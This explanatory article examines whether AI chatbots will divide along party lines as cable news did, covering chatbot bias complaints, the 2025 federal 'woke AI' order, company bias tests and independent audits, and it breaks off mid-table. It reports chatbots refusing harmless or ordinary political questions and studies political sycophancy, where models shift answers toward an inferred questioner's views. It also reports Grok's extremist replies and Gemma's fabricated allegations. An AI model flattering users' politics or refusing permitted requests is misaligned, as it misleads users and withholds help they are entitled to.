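# Will AI chatbots split along party lines as cable news did?

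## The cable news comparison and the chatbots sold as alternatives

An AI chatbot is a program that answers typed questions in ordinary prose. It runs on a large language model (a "model" for short), which learned to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. OpenAI's ChatGPT has the most users in the United States, followed by Google's Gemini. Smaller rivals include Anthropic's Claude and Elon Musk's Grok. Since early 2023, American conservatives have complained that the mainstream chatbots lean left, and several companies, including Musk's, have offered their own chatbots as a remedy. This has prompted comparisons with cable television, where Fox News and MSNBC attracted audiences with opposing politics from a public that used to watch much the same evening news.

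The comparison combines the claim that chatbots will give different accounts of the world depending on who owns them with the claim that Republicans and Democrats will each settle on their own chatbots and stay with them. Both happened with cable news, though a smaller share of the audience split by party than people tend to assume.

### From the Fairness Doctrine to partisan channels

Partisan news is much older than cable. The political scientist Andrew Hall writes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that almost 90% of the urban dailies that covered politics in 1870 advertised a party tie. Neutrality became a selling point only in the twentieth century, as printing got cheaper and journalism turned into a profession.

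The US government once required something like neutrality from broadcasters. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations, adopted the Fairness Doctrine in 1949. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fairness Doctrine*, a station had to give a reasonable share of its airtime to controversial public issues and let its audience hear contrasting views on them. The justification was that frequencies were limited, so a licence for one speaker shut out another, and the Supreme Court accepted that argument in 1969. The FCC dropped the doctrine in 1987. It reasoned that competition among media had grown, that the rule probably violated broadcasters' free speech, and that it backfired by making it safer for stations to avoid controversy altogether, since they got into trouble for leaving out a viewpoint but hardly ever for ignoring an issue.

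The repeal of the fairness doctrine, often said to have produced Fox News, contributed at most indirectly, through talk radio. Lazaryan (2024) points out in *Don't blame Ronald Reagan for Fox News* that the doctrine bound broadcast licensees and never applied to cable, so Fox News would have been free of it anyway when it launched in 1996. Poynter (2021), the journalism institute, credits the repeal with giving Rush Limbaugh a voice, and Limbaugh's success with encouraging the Fox launch.

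Hosseinmardi, Wolken and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking media bias in the growing divide between cable and network news*, classified more than 13 million segments of television news from 2012 to 2022. They measured how much airtime each station gave to 24 topics, and how easily a listener could identify the station from a single word or pair of words. The old broadcast networks, ABC, CBS and NBC, stayed nearly interchangeable throughout. The cable channels moved away from them, and Fox moved away from CNN and MSNBC, which grew more alike. On the language measure, where 0.50 means no difference, Fox started at about 0.54 against the broadcast networks and rose by 0.025. Small differences on this measure add up with every phrase. In the study of congressional speech that introduced it, a listener had a 73% chance of naming the speaker's party after one minute at a score of 0.54. Hard news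 contributed as much to the recent divergence as the opinion shows did.

The split is smaller among audiences. *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* (Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2022) tracked what large national panels watched and browsed between 2016 and 2019. It counted people as partisan-segregated if at least half of their news time went to sources on one side, with CNN counted as left. About 17% of Americans met that test through television, split almost evenly between left and right, and only about 4% met it online. The online habit was also short-lived. Someone who took up a left-wing news diet on the web had about a one-in-five chance of still having it the next month.

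A split like the one in cable news would therefore involve roughly one adult in six, not the whole country. Most people did not settle into partisan websites even though there were plenty of them, so the availability of partisan chatbots would not by itself show that the public was dividing.

### Three ways chatbots could split

Television is one model of a split, but chatbots could divide people in at least three ways. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), David Rozado's report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, describes two of them.

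- *Separate products.* Each side uses its own chatbots, much as Fox and MSNBC viewers have their own channels. Rozado noted that the models of the time held fairly similar views, but expected this to change as it became cheaper to adapt them to a particular ideology or religion.
- *Divided trust.* Everyone has the same few chatbots to choose from. One side takes the answers as authoritative and the other regards them as a tool of manipulation. No partisan product needs to exist for this to happen; it is enough that the mainstream ones all lean the same way.
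- *Political sycophancy.* One chatbot infers what each user already believes and shifts its answers towards it. Television has no real counterpart, because a channel sends the same programme to everybody, while a chatbot writes each answer for one reader.

These three call for different evidence. Separate products would show up as a difference in which brands Republicans and Democrats use, and divided trust as a difference in what they think of the same brand. Sycophancy wouldn't show up in either comparison, so a researcher would have to put the same question to one chatbot as different kinds of user. The three can also work against each other, because a chatbot that agrees with everyone gives nobody a reason to switch to a partisan one.

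### How a chatbot comes to lean

A political lean, meaning a consistent tendency of the answers to favour one side, can enter at four points.

A newly trained model only continues text, and it is more likely to produce the views that appear most often in its training text. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a study by the Washington think tank Brookings, traces the leftward lean of mainstream chatbots to Reddit, whose users lean left, and to Wikipedia. Rozado found a mild leftward lean in models at this early stage, but he also reasoned, from the published training data of some open models, that Wikipedia, journalism and academic papers make up only a small part of the training text. He leaves the origin of the early lean open, which seems the better reading of thin evidence, since the leading companies do not disclose what they train on.

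Next comes fine-tuning, in which the company trains the model further on good answers written by people and on human feedback, meaning people's judgments of which of several answers is better. In Rozado's measurements, the lean grows at this stage. This may be unintentional, since the people rating answers may apply the norms of their own circle or guess at what their employer wants. Part of the increase may not even be real, because models that have not been fine-tuned often ramble, and rambling answers are hard to score for politics. It is clearer that fine-tuning can push a model in either direction at little cost. Rozado's comparison included two experimental models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, whose makers had fine-tuned them on partisan text to make them lean left and right.

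A company can also tilt a chatbot's answers through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions the chatbot receives before the user types anything. The company can rewrite it in minutes, with no new training. Many chatbots also now search the web before they answer, so a company can tilt the result by choosing which sites the chatbot draws on, without changing the model.

Only the first of these steps is very expensive. Anyone who wants to make a partisan chatbot can take someone else's model and work on the other three steps, as most of the brands sold to conservatives have done.

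### Complaints and alternatives, 2023 to 2026

The charge that ChatGPT was "woke" spread among conservatives from a *National Review* article by Nate Hochman, who, according to Vice, had tried to get it to tell stories about Joe Biden's corruption and the horrors of drag queens. *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (USA Today, 2023) described the most widely shared example. ChatGPT refused to write a poem about Donald Trump's good qualities, with the explanation that it did not produce partisan content, and then wrote a warm one about Biden. Researchers at Brookings got the same refusal in mid-April 2023, but when they tried again in early May, ChatGPT was willing to write about Trump.

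OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted to "shortcomings around bias" and promised more neutral default settings and more freedom for users to make the chatbot follow their own preferences. Neutral defaults are a response to divided trust, but following users' preferences leads towards sycophancy if taken far enough.

Would-be competitors appeared within weeks. Musk told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson in April that he would build a rival, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023). Fox News relayed a report that the founder of Gab, a right-wing social network, had similar plans. TUSK, a small browser company, released its chatbot sooner and called it GIPPR, after Ronald Reagan's nickname. GIPPR was a modified version of ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's service, so it needed OpenAI's consent to operate. It lasted about a month. TUSK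 says in Fox Business' *OpenAI forces shutdown of conservative ChatGPT-powered AI bot, creator claims* that OpenAI accused it of breaking rules on deceptive activity. OpenAI did not respond to the outlet, so only TUSK's account is public.

The complaint reached a much wider public in February 2024. Google had just added image generation to Gemini, and users found that its pictures misrepresented the race of Nazis, American Founding Fathers and nineteenth-century senators. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people, and its senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan apologised in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reports the two causes he gave. Google had tuned the feature to show a wide range of people and "failed to account for cases that should clearly not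 show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused harmless requests.

Gemini resumed generating images of people on August 28, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). It used a new image model, Imagen 3, and paying users got access first. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions technical improvements, better test sets and "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a product misbehave. Critics saw the episode as confirmation that Big Tech had an agenda. It is decent evidence that a company's values can get into a product through tuning and produce very bad results, but weak evidence about how Gemini answers a question on taxes. Hall recalls that Gemini's text answers also drew ridicule in February 2024, because the chatbot would not say whether Hitler or Musk's tweets had harmed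 society more.

Musk had already launched his own chatbot, Grok, in 2023, after complaining that ChatGPT was "woke", according to the University of Notre Dame's *How Chatbots became Political*. Grok also answers users publicly on X, Musk's social network, so its failures are public. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI, the company Musk had set up to build Grok, blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. In July Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", which Hall attributes to hasty changes Musk pushed through. PBS reported in June 2026 that European regulators had since opened investigations into antisemitic and sexualised material from Grok. By then Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, ran the business.

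That July, a user on X also asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. "Sorry for this idiotic response," Musk wrote. "Will fix in the morning." The next day, according to Brookings, a new version answered that the biggest threat was birth rates too low to replace the population. No cable owner could change overnight what every presenter says. But changing one answer does not make a chatbot reliably conservative, and later tests have placed Grok on both sides of the centre.

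Gab and Truth Social, the social network owned by Trump's media company, have built chatbots for the right in different ways. Gab fine-tuned its model, Arya, and the resulting chatbot gives conservative answers to nearly everything. Gab's chatbot has also posted tens of thousands of replies on X, some of them spreading antisemitic conspiracy theories, according to *Gab AI*, a warning from Blue Square Alliance, which campaigns against antisemitism. Truth Social's Truth Search runs on Perplexity, an independent company's search chatbot, and the Brookings researchers saw little sign that anyone had tuned it. Truth Search differs in its sources, citing the same handful of conservative outlets whatever the researchers asked. The articles it cited were often irrelevant. For example, a question about public funding for broadcasters brought up articles on Trump at the United Nations and on the Chinese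 Communist Party. Its answers were still left of centre.

Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025, follows a similar pattern. The Grok model writes its articles, and Musk presents it as a replacement for Wikipedia, which he calls "Wokeipedia". Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis compared the two in *What did Elon change?* (2025) and found that much of Grokipedia's text derives closely from Wikipedia's, but that the citations differ far more. Grokipedia cites many more sites that Wikipedia's editors rate as unreliable or have blacklisted, including the conspiracy site Infowars and the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront.

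By 2026 the complaint about the mainstream chatbots had extended to their sources. The Media Research Center, a conservative group that made its name attacking network news, now charges that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude rely on left-wing outlets. Fox News illustrated the charge with a question about Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine. Answers from all three chatbots included little or nothing about the crude old Reddit posts that Fox had just reported, while Grok's answer credited the Fox story. Google replied that Gemini is designed not to favour any ideology or candidate. A single question about a story only days old is weak evidence, but the group's president, David Bozell, called what he saw "the next phase of media bias", and the group is plainly continuing its campaign against network news.

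### Where chatbots differ from channels

People watch news channels for news, but they use chatbots mostly for other things. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February, found that about half use chatbots. Some 42% of adults use them to search for information and only 13% to get news, while 38% of employed adults use them for work. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet has no obvious reason to pick the chatbot that shares their views on immigration. The 13% probably understates political use, since a search for information can be about a candidate or a tax bill. Hall's survey with two colleagues estimated that one in five Americans asks ChatGPT about politics.

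The chatbot market is lopsided. Pew found that 44% of adults use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Microsoft's Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. It did not ask about Arya or Truth Search. Those shares total more than twice the share of adults who use any chatbot, so many people must use several, whereas Muise and colleagues found that television viewers concentrated on their preferred channels. Also, 60% of adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, which they don't have to choose the way a viewer chooses Fox.

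In other respects the comparison may understate the risk. Hall argues that people treat a chatbot more as an adviser than as a broadcaster, and that they cannot easily see the assumptions behind its answers. Fox viewers know the channel leans conservative, but people using a chatbot that leans may never notice, and may be more open to persuasion for that reason.

The economics also differ. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, so the smaller partisan brands adapt or rent existing ones, and quality can suffer. When the Brookings researchers asked Arya 80 questions three times each, its answers varied on 42.5% of them, and it sometimes scrambled the words, writing "agreeStrongly" for "Strongly agree". Rozado expected this quality gap to shrink as freely available models caught up with the leading ones and fine-tuning got cheaper. Partisan chatbots would then be easier to build,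 but they would still have to win users from general-purpose products that people already rely on for work and search.

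## Government pressure and how the companies responded

Nearly every large AI company wants to sell to the US government, which has said since July 2025 that it will buy only politically neutral models. This pressure should make the big chatbots' default political stances more alike and leave less room for separate partisan products. It could also shift all of them at once towards the party in power, if "neutral" comes to mean agreeing with that party.

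### The order and the rules built on it

President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on July 23, 2025. It says federal agencies may buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, puts accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledges uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that it is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

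The only dogma the order names is DEI, which it defines to include distorting facts about race or sex and manipulating which groups appear in a model's output, as Gemini's image generator had done. The definition also includes the "incorporation" of concepts such as systemic racism, unconscious bias and "transgenderism". That part is much harder to apply, because a chatbot can hardly explain systemic racism without using the concept.

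The order covers only what the government buys. Companies may still sell the public chatbots as partisan as they like, and Trump wrote that the federal government should be "hesitant" to regulate how private models work. Even for federal contracts, the order is partly a disclosure rule, because a vendor can be transparent about ideological judgments by handing over its system prompt, specifications or test results. It is unclear whether an openly conservative chatbot such as Gab's Arya could qualify, since it is partisan but doesn't hide its judgments.

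The details came from the White House budget office that December. When its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, restated the neutrality principle, he left out the words "such as DEI". Under his guidance, agencies must ask every vendor of a model for at least:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained and tested the model;
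- tutorials or other guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

For more sensitive uses, an agency can also ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output the filters block, any changes made to satisfy another government's regulations, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. New contracts must include terms on compliance, but agencies need to amend existing ones only "to the extent practicable". Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract and, under the order, have to pay for removing its model.

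By October 2026, two major buyers had put the order into practice quite differently. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for agencies across the government, had drafted a clause that banned "partisan or ideological judgments". Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to the draft, and the neutrality principles were among the contested points (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version took effect on October 19, and formal rulemaking will follow (Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). It drops the ban and instead requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). But the government may run its own tests for "unsolicited ideological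 content" and suspend a model at any time.

The Pentagon kept the original language. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that in an October 20 memo, its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, called compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplied contract templates based on the two principles. The order is therefore in force, but companies selling to civilian agencies now have a vaguer duty, and an official has broad discretion to decide whether they have met it.

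### Missouri's letters and a senator's complaint

Other officials have challenged what chatbots tell the public, which the order does not cover. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about a test in which the Media Research Center had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Three put Trump last and one refused to answer.

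In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) argued that a company may be deceiving customers under Missouri's consumer protection law if it presents its chatbot as a source of unbiased facts and then delivers slanted answers. He also suggested that Microsoft might lose the federal immunity that he said "neutral publishers" enjoy, although the immunity statute, Section 230, has no neutrality requirement. He demanded internal documents on how the chatbot came to rank Trump unfavourably. The case is weak because a ranking of presidents is an opinion, and the chatbots did not even agree on it. Bailey was in effect complaining that the companies had not censored their products enough. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* pointed out that House Republicans were at the same time investigating whether the Biden administration had pressed AI companies to censor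 them.

In Congress, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had a more serious complaint. Gemma, a Google model meant for developers, had answered a question about her with a made-up accusation of sexual misconduct and links to news articles that did not exist. It had also made up a child rape allegation against the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google on October 30 that this was defamation and part of a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures". Within days Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, its public testing site, though developers could still get it. Google said it had never intended the model for factual questions, according to Engadget's *Google removes AI model after it allegedly accused a senator*.

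The fabrications were real, but the evidence of political bias is thin. Models produce false claims about all sorts of people, and Blackburn did not compare Gemma's answers about Republicans with its answers about Democrats. Her follow-up letter, quoted in the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025), noted that Gemini, Google's main model, did not produce the false accusation when asked the same question. That weakens her charge, because it suggests that Gemma was less capable or less guarded, not that Google as a whole was hostile to conservatives. Still, Blackburn got Gemma pulled from a public site in less than a week without any new law.

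### The case against the order, and the replies

Democrats and civil liberties groups object first on free speech grounds. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to six AI companies on the day the order was signed, urging them to fight it. In his office's *Markey says Trump’s AI Action Plan and Executive Order are “factually baseless”* (2025), he argues that companies with large federal contracts will avoid any speech that might upset the administration. The Electronic Frontier Foundation concedes that the government may choose to buy only services that reflect its own views, but objects that changes made to win contracts "often roll down to the user". The Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute, gives the example of a student who asks ChatGPT about climate change and gets much the same answer as an official at the Environmental Protection Agency.

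Defenders of the order answer that a buyer can set standards for what it buys. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025), judges the order "likely constitutional". That seems right for the purchasing rule on its face, but the rule could still affect the chatbots sold to the public if companies don't keep separate versions for the government. Companies have little reason to want several politically different versions of an expensive product.

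The most widely shared objection to the order is that it is vague. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls neutrality a worthy goal that does not translate into "concrete, easily enforced public policies". Rozenshtein grants that the principles are "imperfectly articulated" but finds them reasonable. According to Jewish World Review, some analysts thought the order less heavy-handed than they had feared. The order tells the budget office to allow for technical limits and to let vendors comply in different ways, but loose wording helps companies only while officials are friendly to them.

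Critics also ask who decides what is neutral. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the same outlet that the administration would probably call any information about transgender care "woke", which is "inherently a point of view". The Leadership Conference (2025), a civil rights coalition, said that woke AI does not exist and that the real problem is AI that discriminates. Trump did not help the order's defenders when he said at the signing that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, as Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports. Their best reply is that the order's text prohibits partisan judgments in general and does not prescribe conservative ones.

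How officials apply that text matters more, and so far their record supports the critics. The AI policy scholar Merve Hickok belongs to a coalition that told the budget office that Grok violates the order, citing its "white genocide" replies and its repetition of Holocaust-denial talking points. The administration kept expanding Grok's use, including on a Pentagon platform open to more than 3 million people. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) adds that most leading vendors already had contracts, which the guidance barely covers, and that the guidance relies on vendors' own test scores. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Hickok writes that the administration had not acted on that by March 2026. GSA has since gained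 the right to run its own tests, which would address part of her complaint if the agency uses it.

### What the companies did

The largest developers have all moved towards neutrality in their public commitments, some of them before the order. OpenAI wrote in the February 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a public rulebook for how its models should behave, that ChatGPT should take an objective point of view by default. On contested questions, it should describe the significant positions fairly and give each attention in proportion to its support. Users can still ask for a one-sided essay or set standing preferences.

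OpenAI tested its models against that standard in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, published in October 2025. The company wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, phrasing each question in several ways, from charged liberal to charged conservative. A model then graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, offering political opinions as its own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed 30% less bias than their predecessors. The models stayed close to objective on neutral questions but showed more bias on emotional ones, and charged liberal prompts had a larger effect than charged conservative ones.

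It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in actual use showed any political bias. That number is less impressive than it sounds because it counts all answers, and most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with politics.

Anthropic had a more immediate reason to publish. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of scaring the public to win regulation that would suit it, and of trying to bring in "woke AI" through Democratic states' laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Claude was not unusually biased and cited Rozado's report for the Manhattan Institute, which had rated Claude less biased than most rivals.

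Three weeks later Anthropic released its own test, *Measuring political bias in Claude*. It gave models 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for the same task from opposite political sides, and checked whether both got equally thorough and willing help. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's models did not score highest, which counts in the test's favour. But equal help is a narrow measure of neutrality, because a model could score well and still lean heavily to one side when someone asks it a question.

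Meta went furthest in accepting the conservative complaint. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that all leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics, and it blamed the training text on the internet. It claimed that Llama 4 refused far fewer political questions than the previous version and showed a strong political lean half as often, about the same rate as Grok. In August, as part of a legal settlement, Meta made the conservative activist Robby Starbuck an adviser on political bias. He had sued because Meta's chatbot falsely said he had taken part in the January 6 riot at the Capitol.

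The main criticism of these tests is that each company wrote the questions, defined bias and graded the answers with its own model. A grader trained on the same text and by the same staff as the model under test may share its biases and rate a slanted answer as balanced. Anthropic repeated its grading with OpenAI's GPT-5, which agreed with Claude's grades about nine times in ten, and published the test for others to run. This makes favouritism less likely, but the two models could still share a political bias.

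Scores depend heavily on the choice of test. Llama 4 was about level with Grok on Meta's measure but 30 points behind a newer Grok on Anthropic's. The companies now aim at similar targets, but their own scores cannot establish that the chatbots have become more alike, let alone that they have reached the centre.

### Letting users set the values

Some researchers doubt that any single default can satisfy everyone and propose *pluralistic alignment*, building models to serve people with differing values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes several forms. A model can set out the range of reasonable views in one answer, which is roughly what OpenAI's default requires. It can adopt a perspective the user picks, so that a religious conservative and a secular liberal each get advice that starts from their own values. Or it can vary its answers to match how common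 each view is in a population, which is more useful for simulating a survey than for advising one person.

Letting users set a chatbot's values appeals to companies because they no longer have to choose whose idea of neutrality to build in. It also fits the federal order, which exempts judgments that the user prompts. But it could create private echo chambers. In *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), Kirk and colleagues warned that models fitted to each person could reinforce that person's biases and deepen polarisation, and they proposed limits on personalisation. Critics can watch Fox's broadcasts and object to them, but they don't see the answers a chatbot personalises for someone else.

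If the setting changes only the values a chatbot argues from, and not the facts it states, users on both sides can still check the same claims. A setting that users choose and can switch off is also less troubling than political sycophancy, where the chatbot guesses a user's views and agrees with them. But values and facts are hard to separate on subjects such as crime or climate, and a company that wants to keep its users has little incentive to separate them strictly.

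### China

In China the state decides which political line chatbots follow. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power. *Trump's 'anti-woke AI' order* (Bellan, 2025) reports that Western researchers soon noticed models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese firms sidestepping questions critical of the Communist Party. *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*, an Associated Press story carried by WCCB Charlotte, likened Trump's order to this approach. But the American order sets terms only for AI sold to the federal government, while the Chinese rules bind every service open to the public and leave no room for an opposition chatbot. Chatbots therefore split by country. A Chinese and an American model may give incompatible accounts of Tiananmen Square, but users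 in China have no domestic chatbots with rival politics to choose between.

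## Tests of what chatbots say about politics

Independent researchers have tested in several ways whether American chatbots have rival politics. The cheapest test is a political quiz. Having people read and rate a chatbot's answers costs more but is closer to ordinary use. The newest studies check whether the answers change depending on who is asking.

### Political quizzes

A political quiz is a forced-choice test, so the model has to pick one of the offered answers. In 2024 Rozado gave such tests to 24 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Their answers received labels such as "Progressive", "Democratic" and "Green", according to AllSides' *A.I. IS left-wing and biased against conservatives, study confirms* (2024). Grok leaned the same way as the other models.

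People seldom ask a chatbot to tick a box, so for his 2025 report Rozado added three measures based on free text. He compared the models' vocabulary with that of Congress, where Democrats favour phrases like "gun violence" and Republicans "southern border". He also had a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, label the models' policy recommendations as left, centre or right, and score how warmly they wrote about 290 public figures. The finished chatbots leaned left on average by all four measures. Models that had not been fine-tuned leaned mildly left in their free text but scored near the centre on the quizzes.

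Rozado's combined ranking placed Grok as the second least biased model, though still moderately left. Google made both the least biased model, the small Gemma 1.1, and two of the most biased, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash. Rozado notes that his vocabulary measure could mislead because Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English. But when he tried the measure on a million articles, it matched existing ratings of news outlets well.

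Brookings repeated the quiz method on seven chatbots in 2025, after Trump's executive order on "woke AI". It used the Political Compass, which has 62 statements on social and economic issues, and a 16-question Pew quiz. Researchers asked each question three times in fresh chats and pressed the chatbot up to five times if it refused. Grok had moved noticeably to the right on the Political Compass since earlier testing, but the Pew quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal". The other mainstream chatbots that answered still leaned left, with no sign yet that pressure from Washington had moved them. Gemini refused every question, and the newest Claude model refused far more than its predecessor. When the Pew quiz asked for ratings of the two parties out of 100, nearly every chatbot gave both 50 or declined, but Gab's Arya gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70.

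Quiz results can change with the wording of a question and don't always carry over to other political tasks. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites a study in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 Swiss referendums.

The results also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 responses from six models to questions from the same two quizzes and from Pew's opinion surveys, varying only a sentence that introduced the questioner. On the 500 survey questions that most divide the parties, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans 70–77% of the time when the question had no introduction. That range fell to 14–43% when the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when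 the questioner claimed to be a progressive Democrat. The average shift to the right was about eight times the shift to the left, but models that are already closer to Democrats on three-quarters of the questions have little room to move further left.

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that a bare quiz question isn't neutral either. When they asked the models to describe the likely questioner, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When they asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. The standard tests may therefore partly measure how models adjust their answers to suit a questioner they take to be liberal.

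But this can't explain most of the lean. Presenting the questioner as a student doing civics homework made almost no difference, and presenting them as an "ordinary American" or a retiree moved the answers only slightly to the right. A user who gives no hint of their politics probably gets much the same left-leaning answers as the researcher. The quizzes are a much worse guide to the answers a user gets after revealing that they are conservative.

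### Answers rated by readers

Hall and two other political scientists, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, let the public decide what counts as slanted. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to 10,007 Americans, who made about 180,000 judgments. On 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw a left-wing slant in nearly all the models' answers, according to Stanford's business school. Republicans saw more slant than Democrats did and found it in all eight companies' models. Democrats found it in seven of the eight, which makes it hard to attribute the result to conservative grievance.

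In the latest run, on models released by late summer 2025, readers rated every major model except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, and Grok as the most left-leaning. Hall also reports in Free Systems that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers without a slant, although partisans rated answers that favoured their own side higher than their opponents did. Some readers may have called an answer unslanted because they liked it, so this is only moderately strong evidence that people want neutrality. The same research found that models' judgments of political bias often differ from the public's, which weakens the evidence from the companies' self-tests and from the parts of Rozado's ranking that relied on GPT-4o-mini.

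An answer can have no visible slant and still satisfy nobody, as a refusal often does. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines neutrality by approval from people who disagree. The definition first rules out any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. Of the remaining answers, the neutral one has the smallest difference between the two sides' average approval scores, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|.

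To apply this, the researchers recruited 7,434 Americans. Each participant stated a position on four of 20 issues and rated one answer on each of the four, without knowing which model had written it. The questions came from Reddit posts that ranged from neutral to angry. On a scale from 0 to 1, the default answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 0.72 from people on the liberal side of an issue and 0.60 from those on the conservative side, the widest gap of the five models tested. Llama, Gemini and Claude also did better with the liberal side. Grok 4.1's ratings were balanced, at 0.61 and 0.60, but neither side liked its answers much. On 19 of the 20 issues, another kind of answer did better with one side and no worse with the other.

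Stray and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write answers with a short paragraph for each side. These scored 0.69 with liberals and 0.68 with conservatives, against about 0.75 for an answer that argued only the reader's own side. GPT-5.4 had shown the widest gap by default, but it nearly closed that gap when told to. The drop in approval was much larger on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26%, mostly because they objected to hearing the other side at all. The definition is meant for disputes over values, and an answer that both sides approve of can still be wrong about the facts.

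The Washington Post tested six chatbots in June 2026 by checking which side's arguments appeared in their answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that the share of answers containing only left-leaning arguments was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini presented both sides in the other 93%. A year and a half earlier, Rozado had ranked Gemini 1.5 among the most biased models.

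By this measure, the chatbots differ a lot in how often they leave out the right's arguments, but none mostly leaves out the left's. Even Arya, the most conservative chatbot in the Brookings quizzes, gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Gab's fine-tuning may have taught it to choose conservative options without much changing how it argues, or Gab may have changed the model between the two tests. The Decoder cautions that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus, so a one-sided answer is not always biased.

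### Why Grok lands on both sides

The sharpest split in any of these tests came just before the 2026 midterm elections. Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races, and told them to name one candidate and not to hedge. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its picks and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%. Each usually favored the same party even in districts that leaned heavily the other way. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

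Those percentages leave out refusals, which were common. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), which uses Convovo's published data, counts 1,437 answers from each model, three for each of 479 races. Grok refused 375 times and GPT 313 times. Counting refusals, Grok named a Republican in about two-thirds of its answers, and GPT named a Democrat in about three-quarters. The gap is still very large, and it is hard to reconcile with Grok's earlier results.

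| Test | Time and version | Task | Result for Grok |
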